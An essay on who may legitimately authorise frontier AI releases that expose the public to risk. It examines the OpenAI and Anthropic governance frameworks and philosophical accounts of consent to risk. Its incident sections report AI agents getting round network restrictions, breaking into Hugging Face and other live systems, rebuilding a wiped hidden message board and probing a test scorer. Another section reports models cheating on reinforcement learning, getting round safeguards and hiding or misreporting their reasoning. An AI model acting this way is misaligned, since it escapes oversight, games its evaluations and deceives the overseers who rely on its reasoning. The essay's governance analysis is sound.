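# Who may legitimately authorise AI releases that expose the public to risk

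## What it is to authorise a risky release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and test these models, then decide whether to release them. A released model can harm people who never use it. If a criminal uses one to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though nobody asked them before the release. Exposing other people to a chance of harm they did not choose is called a risk imposition, whether or not the harm occurs. Driving a car is also a risk imposition, so an act can be one without being wrong. Frontier models are a hard case because a handful of people in one company can impose a risk on almost everyone, and it is unclear what gives them the right to do so.

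### The example release

Suppose five executives of an AI company meet to approve a new model. The model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident in its first year that kills 1,000 people, who could be anywhere in the world. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.1. If the risk falls evenly on 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying in the accident is 0.1 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 80 billion.

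That risk is next to nothing when judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand. An *ex post* judgement considers what the people finally harmed could object to, which is that five people agreed to risk a thousand deaths. The accident would also be far above the threshold for catastrophe in SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI, which starts at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. The risk also accumulates across releases, so a hundred models with the same independent risk would together carry about a 1 per cent chance of at least one such accident.

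These numbers are fictitious, and there are no agreed real ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the reasons. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system, has no historical record from which to estimate its frequency. A single risk may also arise through many interacting scenarios, which one score would hide. Informed people's estimates therefore differ enormously. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. His figure covers the technology as a whole rather than one model, so it cannot correct the example, but it does show how much uncertainty the example leaves out. Assuming an agreed figure is still useful,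 because people who all agreed that the risk was 1 in 10,000 could still disagree about whether five executives may accept it on behalf of everyone else.

### Four roles

Somebody has to assess the risk, which in the example is 1 in 10,000, and somebody has to set the acceptable level by deciding whether a chance of that size is tolerable. Authorising the release means deciding to permit it and answering for that decision. Executing it means building the model, shipping it and operating it once it is authorised.

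Under general standards for risk management, which Ziosi and colleagues follow, an organisation first sets its criteria, then compares the measured risk with them, and only then decides on release. A company that sets its limit after seeing the risk estimate can choose a limit that fits the estimate. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the tolerable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies mostly set their own limits in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Ziosi and colleagues note that these limits are usually capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, and do not directly state how likely or severe the harm would be. Executives might therefore approve a model without ever seeing a probability of harm, such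 as 1 in 10,000.

Finding a risk tolerable does not settle whether to release the model. The same paper treats the choice between releasing, delaying, restricting and adding safeguards as a further decision with its own criteria, because it also depends on the benefits. An executive could accept that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is within the limit and still refuse to release a model because it does little that older ones cannot. Different people can therefore assess the risk and authorise the release, even within one firm. Under Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the team that tests for critical capabilities reports to senior leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision.

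Authorising a release also differs from being able to stop one. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that before a rocket launch, controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This power to block or halt, called stop authority, is narrower than the power to authorise, because a station that can hold a launch cannot order one. It is still much more than the power to advise. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outside evaluators of frontier models can at present examine them and give warnings but cannot stop anything.

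The same paper adds that a release comes last in a chain of perhaps hundreds of decisions, such as which evaluations to run or which incidents to class as minor. If those decisions have already made the release inevitable, the five signatures only record what other people decided. A theory of who may authorise a release therefore has to cover the earlier decisions as well as the final approval.

### What counts as a release

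Public release is the clearest case. A company can instead restrict access in several ways, such as admitting users in stages or giving the model only to customers it has vetted.

Internal deployment is a less obvious case of risky release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes it from development, when the tool is not yet doing real work. Internal deployment is cautious in one way, since the users are employees whom the company knows. But companies often give staff versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may grant them powers that no customer gets, such as changing the company's code or launching the training of further models. Customers, researchers and journalists also cannot examine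 an internal model for faults as they can a public one.

Legislators have not agreed on whether to regulate only the external release of AI models or their internal use as well. In the United States, a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be enforced only for external release, on Kwon and Casper's reading. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not trigger that duty, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). But the framework that the same statute requires must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors*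 (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Companies cannot be sure that a court would adopt this wider meaning, so it is weaker than an explicit duty.

Tests can also affect the outside world. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this account from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. No human directed the individual steps, and engineers who saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in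 which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

A release decision is best understood as a decision to let a model be used outside the setting where it was tested, including wide use inside the company. A contained test is not a release. But anyone who approves a test that could reach live systems still imposes a risk on strangers. In the Hugging Face case, strangers bore that risk although nobody had decided to expose them to it.

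### The developer's decision and the customer's

Once a model is available, the organisations using it make their own decisions. A hospital decides whether an AI agent may send a patient's file to an insurer, and a bank decides whether one may move money. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) separates these decisions from the decision to release. He argues that the provider or another "upstream" authority should decide whether to release a capability or give it access to dangerous tools, because the provider sees the signs of catastrophic risk first. He would leave decisions about particular actions to the organisation that carries them out, because it knows the local facts and bears the consequences. Where both kinds of risk are serious, he wants two approvals.

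Wang concedes that he may be biased because he is close to one of the products his argument favours, a system that records and certifies the approval of each AI action. Even so, the distinction between using a model and releasing it holds. A hospital that declines to use a model protects its patients from mistakes the hospital might make with it, but neither the hospital nor any number of other careful customers can undo the release, so a criminal can still use the same model elsewhere.

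Wang's reasons for the two allocations differ, however. He gives the customer the final decision because the customer bears the consequences. By that test, the final decision on the example release would belong to the 8 billion people who might be among the dead. Wang instead gives it to the provider or another upstream body because that body has early knowledge. Whether knowledge can confer a right to decide for others remains in dispute.

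### Having the right to decide and deciding well

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, whereas a decision is justified if good reasons support it, whoever makes it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, found that writers on automated decision systems, the software that helps decide bail, loans or school places, often confuse the two. Some treat a system as legitimate because the public accepts it, others because it is fair, accurate, efficient or run by experts.

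Stone and Mittelstadt borrow three questions from the philosopher Seth Lazar: whether someone uses power for the right ends, whether they use it in the right way, and whether they are the right person to use it. Legitimacy in their sense concerns only the third question. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) draws the same distinction in different terms, using "authority" for the right to exercise power and "legitimacy" for its exercise within proper limits and procedures.

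In Stone and Mittelstadt's central case, you invest well and care about a friend who spends on impulse and likes bad bets. You would manage her money better than she does, but that gives you no right to manage it. If you did so behind her back, your choices could be wise and still not be yours to make. If she puts her savings into something foolish, the choice is unwise but still hers. The distinction between choosing well and having the right to choose also applies to the example release. Even if the five executives weighed the benefits against the 0.1 expected deaths so carefully that no one could fault the result, any of the 8 billion people could still ask who had put the executives in charge. Conversely, a body that everyone had properly empowered would have the right to decide, but it would decide badly if it approved the model without reading a warning from its own staff.

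Good reasons can sometimes justify a use of power without giving anyone the right to it. Apartheid South Africa was an illegitimate state, yet preventing murder was reason enough for it to enforce its laws against murder. Stone and Mittelstadt say that this reason justifies the use of power but does not make the state legitimate. Lazar says that a "moral residue" remains in such cases, and that the excuse works only if no less objectionable means would achieve a comparably valuable end. On this view, a company that defends a release by citing its model's benefits has to show that the public could not have had them through a decision by someone better entitled to make it.

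Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, whom Stone and Mittelstadt cite as opponents, reject the separation. They tie the legitimacy of power to results, so anyone who would achieve the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative may hold it. If they are right, finding the rightful authoriser means finding the best one. The case of the friend counts against them, because it shows that skill alone does not entitle you to decide. But her money is plainly hers, and a risk spread over the whole world belongs to nobody in that way, so the case leaves open who is entitled to decide when everyone has a stake.

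A second difference is that Stone and Mittelstadt write about people judged by a system, while a frontier release involves no judgment of anyone in particular. Their definition of power, the ability to make decisions unilaterally that affect other people's interests, is still broad enough to cover a release. But they also assume that powers which are already legitimate need no further justification, and a company's ordinary freedom to sell what it makes is presumably one of those. Whether approving a frontier model needs its own justification therefore depends largely on whether it is one more product launch or a new kind of power over people who never dealt with the company.

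Legality does not settle the question either. According to MultiState, SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework for reviewing its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy. The developer still makes the decision, and the five executives could meet every such requirement and act lawfully. One could argue that a legislature authorises companies to choose when it regulates a practice and leaves the final choice to them, much as states license insurers without setting each premium. Even then, California's legislature would have authorised the choice only on behalf of Californians, and the thousand people killed could live anywhere.

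Public acceptance is even weaker evidence of legitimacy, because people can be wrong about an institution. The sociologist Max Weber based authority on people's belief in it, and many social scientists have followed him in measuring legitimacy by belief. But people thought Volkswagen and Enron were upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with AI, because people grow reluctant to question an institution once it is part of their daily lives. They still consider acceptance a rough guide, and its loss puts pressure on companies. But a chatbot's popularity shows only that people like using it, and many of the people its maker puts at risk have never used it.

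A good outcome does not vindicate anyone either. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the example release kills nobody, however carelessly the executives decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether the deciders disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. These are sound tests of how well someone decided, but a person with no authority to decide could pass them all.

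The most direct answer to who may approve the example release is the people exposed to the risk, since their lives are at stake. A second answer is the developer, which made the model, knows it best and may ordinarily do what the law does not forbid. A third is that only a public authority may approve it, because only a body that acts for everyone can accept a risk on everyone's behalf. A fourth is independent experts, who can understand the danger and have nothing to gain from the sale. A regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration may satisfy both the third and fourth answers while its experts agree with the government that appointed them, but when they disagree, the two answers conflict over who should decide.

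## Who decides at the frontier companies now

Five executives approve the example release. At OpenAI one person can approve a real release, and at Anthropic two people can. At both companies and at Amazon, staff assess the danger and someone more senior decides. The companies differ in who can overrule that decision and who can remove the people who made it.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' ability to help make biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or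 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The example accident, with 1,000 deaths, might therefore be too small for the framework to cover.

Before OpenAI deploys a model, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If it has, a second report sets out how the harm could come about, which safeguards would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence or proposes other conditions.

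At OpenAI, the final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person accepts any remaining risk and decides whether to release. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A chief executive who finds the group's advice too cautious can overrule it and appoint different members the following year.

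OpenAI's framework places only the board above the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. But OpenAI can release a model without waiting for the committee. If the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the board can have it withdrawn, though by then people will have used it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it in time. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so the power to reverse decisions afterwards is least useful against the dangers the framework addresses.

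For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the tests it ran, the results and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions to protect trade secrets or safety, but it sets no deadline for doing so. It brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants them and they are available. In May 2026, the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet disclosure rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

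### Anthropic's procedure

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. Staff experts assess the risks and write the draft, and colleagues, usually joined by trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. The Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

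Anthropic publishes the reports on a schedule, so it can release a model between two of them. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves such releases based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it gives itself 30 days after recognising those risks to publish the analysis. Staff may therefore use a model for weeks before outsiders learn that the company considers it more dangerous than earlier models.

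The chief executive and the officer cannot decide alone when an argument from marginal risk plays a major role. For example, Anthropic might think a risk of 1 in 10,000 too high in itself, but argue that its model would add little to the danger because rivals already sell models that are just as risky. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, describes the condition more broadly, as covering decisions "partly based" on marginal risk. The difference matters because companies in a competitive industry take some account of rivals in almost any decision, and the policy does not name anyone outside the company to judge whether this played a major role.

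OpenAI has a similar provision but requires no extra approval. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly that it is doing so and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Marginal risk became more important to Anthropic with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. Until then the company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, and its 2025 policy required this even while the safeguards a model needed were not ready. Version 3.0 separates what the company expects to achieve alone from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried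 on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. This protects the public less than the old commitment did, because outsiders could hold the company to that commitment but cannot make it choose to pause.

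Version 3.0 does make Anthropic explain more, since each Risk Report must state whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. GovAI observes that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that it considers the risk across the industry unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed. People could learn from the developer itself that they face an unacceptable risk and still have no say in whether to take it.

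Outside reviewers can publicly criticise Anthropic's Risk Reports, but they cannot delay a release. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Without a request from the Trust, a review is compulsory only if a model could automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment publicly, by which time the chief executive and the officer have already decided.

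Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### Who controls Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its prospectus shows who can replace the people who approve its releases. The Trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But it can elect and remove a majority of the directors, so it could install a board willing to dismiss him.

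Anthropic's seven co-founders own, through a company named Founder LLC, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Holders of ordinary shares have the rest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the founders directs the share, so while all seven remain, any four can decide how to vote it. They can also vote it in elections for the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

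This structure makes it hard for outside investors to force the company to release models faster, but it also protects the people who decide on releases. Amodei approves Risk Reports as chief executive and votes as a founder. His sister Daniela, another founder, is the company's president and chairs the board that he informs of his decisions. He held about 245 million ordinary shares at the end of September, so a successful release can make him richer, although the founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity.

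The Trust is the main counterweight to the founders, but its strength is in some doubt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. On his reading, the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and the Trust will run it after that. He also thinks the Trust looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

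Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The warning makes it easier for the company to forgo profit for safety, but does not oblige it to. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, its directors must also weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct against those of its shareholders, but the people affected have no vote in electing the directors.

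### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of their rules for models they deploy, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an OpenAI test. The company was measuring the ability of a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model to carry out cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. The database the models broke into held the answers to the test.

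METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

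OpenAI had left out the guardrails on purpose. Its framework calls for tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse a request, because only these show what a determined criminal could get from the model. This is a sound way to measure what a model can do, but the model runs in its most dangerous form before the Safety Advisory Group has any results to judge. The framework requires a go/no-go decision only for deployments, so staff could begin a test like this one without one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the incident to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers.

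The Australian government was affected too. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on its portal for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has acknowledged that the company should have been much faster.

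In another case, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since promised regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, and issued the first six on 16 September. Still, in these cases the company that exposed people to a risk also decided whether and when to tell them.

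The incident changed how OpenAI controls its models before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

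These protections for strangers are stronger, but the company still makes the decision. OpenAI writes in a blog post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. That is looser than the 2025 framework, which requires the group to review every deployment in scope, though the blog post may simply be less exact than a policy.

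### What the companies held back and what they released

In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dated from 2023. It had also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for deployment. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The extra monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

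Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a power to stop unproven until someone has used or tested it. After August, OpenAI could say that it had used its power to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also ask which person ordered the stop and would have been accountable for carrying on, because they think responsibility is lost when it belongs only to a committee or a job title.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. When it published the framework, OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had become OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws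 in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The same post set out the safeguards that OpenAI now required. The company began to release the model that month, with access to its most powerful cyber functions restricted.

OpenAI set the standard for Critical models when it already had a Critical model it wanted to release, so it could have fitted the standard to the model. In its defence, it had said in advance that it would write the missing rules before it needed them, and it imposed real delays while it did so. Under its framework, changes to the rules also follow the same path as releases. The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive or a delegate decides, unless the board intervenes. Anthropic separates rule-making from release decisions somewhat better, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can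 only propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust.

Both companies have also kept models from the general public. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI cites the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month, and Zvi Mowshowitz noted then that the two models scored equally on one index of capabilities.

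These decisions are evidence that the companies will not release everything they can sell. OpenAI gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished flagship model, during a close race. But it could have chosen to release the model, and it was again the judge of its own reasons for thinking the next one safe enough. Restricted releases also leave the decision to the company, which vets customers and decides on everyone else's behalf who can be trusted with a dangerous capability.

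### Employees who doubt that the newest models can be released

Some of the people who know Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models best think the companies should not release them at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, according to the report, the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

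The sources say that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and that more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting round safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, the evidence that reaches decision-makers is becoming less reliable as their decisions become more important. Some insiders think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

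Employees with direct knowledge of the models also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to delays in the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

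The report is good evidence that serious disagreement exists inside both companies. It is much weaker evidence of how common the doubts are, because the sources are anonymous, not all of them work at the companies, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. Outsiders also cannot check what the sources say about models that nobody outside the companies has used.

The frameworks give employees who disagree some ways to be heard. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and sends the staff comments it collects to the board and the Trust along with the report. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Both companies have channels for reporting breaches of the rules. But a release can follow every rule and still seem reckless to the people who built the model, who then have no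 breach to report. They can object or resign, but neither framework lets them stop the release.

The companies are discussing a proposal to keep their most capable models for internal use only. This would deny criminals direct access to the models, but the public would lose most of the benefits. The public would also still be exposed to risk, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged this, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

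## The view that those exposed must agree

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks permission from the people a release could harm. One view is that nobody may release a risky model without their permission. If others may not injure you without your consent, it seems that they may not risk your life without it either. But almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk, so defenders of this view have to explain which risks need permission and how billions of people could give it.

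### A right against exposure to risk

Suppose someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the stranger never finds out. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that this seems to violate the stranger's rights, although it harms nobody. No amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and the state could punish it. People therefore seem to have a right against being exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right against harm itself.

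If that right has no exceptions, it forbids many ordinary activities. Any car journey could kill a pedestrian, and even making toast has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

One reply is that the right not to be put at risk without agreeing covers only risks above a threshold, such as 1 in 500,000. Smith doubts this, using the example of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers with a single bullet among them. Someone who picks a revolver at random and fires it once at a stranger imposes a risk of 1 in 600,000. That is below the threshold, but they still may not do it for fun.

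In Smith's other case, a man has a toxic chemical to dispose of. If he dumps it in a pond, his only neighbour there has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A threshold between those two figures would forbid the pond and allow the river, even though dumping in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody. The example release is an extreme version of the river case, since each person's risk is 1 in 80 billion, which is below any threshold that would permit driving. Under such a threshold, a company could make a risk permissible just by spreading it over enough people.

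Another reply is that people may impose risks if they pay compensation. Robert Nozick considered both thresholds and compensation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights, and admitted that risk was a serious problem for theories like his. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) argues that both replies face practical difficulties, and that paralysis seems to defeat the right unless somebody can say where the threshold lies. Compensation could become unworkable because, if every exposure created a debt, a driver would owe something to each pedestrian she passed. It is also least useful where the harm is worst. The company in the example could insure itself and pay the families of 1,000 victims, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money.

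The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that even tiny risks infringe rights, but thinks that a good enough reason can make an infringement permissible. For example, you may take a drug from someone else's stockpile if that is the only way to save your life, even though you infringe the owner's rights. Smith replies that a right against risk would be worth very little if a wish for toast could outweigh it. McCarthy must also explain why you may impose the tiny risk of making toast but not play a game of roulette with 100,000 revolvers. His answer is that only the roulette player means to endanger someone. Smith then imagines that your toaster is broken and a neighbour offers you toast if you play the game on a stranger. Playing is hardly any better when all you want is the toast. AI companies do not intend the accidents their models may cause either, but Smith's case shows that this is not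 much of a defence if their reason for taking the risk is weak.

Smith proposes asking how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how probable. If a gun fires with a bullet in the chamber, nothing has malfunctioned, whereas a fatal toaster fire needs a special explanation, such as faulty wiring. On this approach, a company whose models have already escaped their restrictions during tests would find it harder to call another escape a freak accident.

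These arguments assume that exposure can wrong someone who comes to no harm, and that assumption also needs explaining. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work fall seriously ill. Each man either has the traits that make the toxin dangerous to him or lacks them. The 25 per cent figure reflects what observers do not know about the men, and it makes no difference to any of them. Perry still thinks that exposing them can infringe their rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in their health itself.

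John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues that exposing people to risk can wrong them by reducing their autonomy. A person who hides traps in a wood deprives everyone who uses it of safe walks, including those who never step on a trap. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Oberdiek's book then uses contractarian principles, which ask what people could agree to, to work out how much risk is permissible. His account fits AI well in one respect, because nobody can move out of reach of a model that could attack hospitals anywhere, whereas a walker can avoid the wood. But it is hard to believe that a 1 in 80 billion chance of death leaves anyone with fewer ways to live. Oberdiek can explain why exposure sometimes wrongs people who are never hurt, but it does not follow that the example release wrongs anyone.

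### A fair practice in place of permission

Steigleder's own solution is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, since otherwise nobody would be free to do much. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks what could count as a sufficient reason in a society where everyone endangers everyone else. He answers that only a fair social practice can override the right against exposure.

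Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019), in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, set out his two conditions. First, the exposure must belong to a "persistently justice-seeking social practice of risk-taking" that works to the person's advantage, and she must actually accept the practice by using its benefits. Second, she must have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify it. Driving can meet these conditions because road users endanger one another, nearly everyone gains from the roads, and no driver has a special right to set the rules. Dangerous work fails the first condition if it leaves labourers slightly better off while their employers take most of the gains. Sensible risks imposed by a kind dictator fail the second, because the people exposed have too little influence over them.

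The example release does badly on Hansson's test. Someone who has never used the model has not accepted anything by using it, and none of the 8 billion people has any influence over the five executives. The company could reply that consulting the public would take so long that the benefits would be lost, and Hansson's wording allows this reply. But the company would have to show this for each way of giving people more say, including simpler ones such as letting an elected body set the acceptable level of risk.

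A company could also defend itself by describing the practice more broadly. Rogers and colleagues tried the conditions on a breast-screening service, a commercial genome test and a guideline on blood pressure, and found them hard to apply, partly because healthcare has no clear boundaries. AI has no clear boundaries either. If the practice is this one release, many of the people at risk get nothing from it. If the practice is AI in general, someone who has never used a chatbot may still take a medicine that AI helped to find. If the practice is modern technology, almost everyone has accepted it. The broader the description, the easier the first condition is to meet and the less it protects anyone from a particular release. Broadening the description helps less with the second condition, because calling the release part of modern technology gives people no more influence over it.

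### Why individual consent fails for a public risk

In medicine, a patient who understands the risks of an operation can accept or refuse them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, draws on Hansson to conclude that the same rule could not govern AI. It would give everyone at risk a veto over any project that affects many people. If only one person in a billion refused the example release, about eight people would refuse, and any one of them could stop it. The same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made societies rich.

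Anything less than a veto is not informed consent. A majority vote, for instance, still exposes the losing side to the risk and, in Hansson's words, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A vote may still be a legitimate way to decide, but it gives a public body authority over those who disagree, which is a different answer to the question of who may decide. Häggström thinks AI companies need collective rather than unanimous consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough about it. He says nothing like this has happened.

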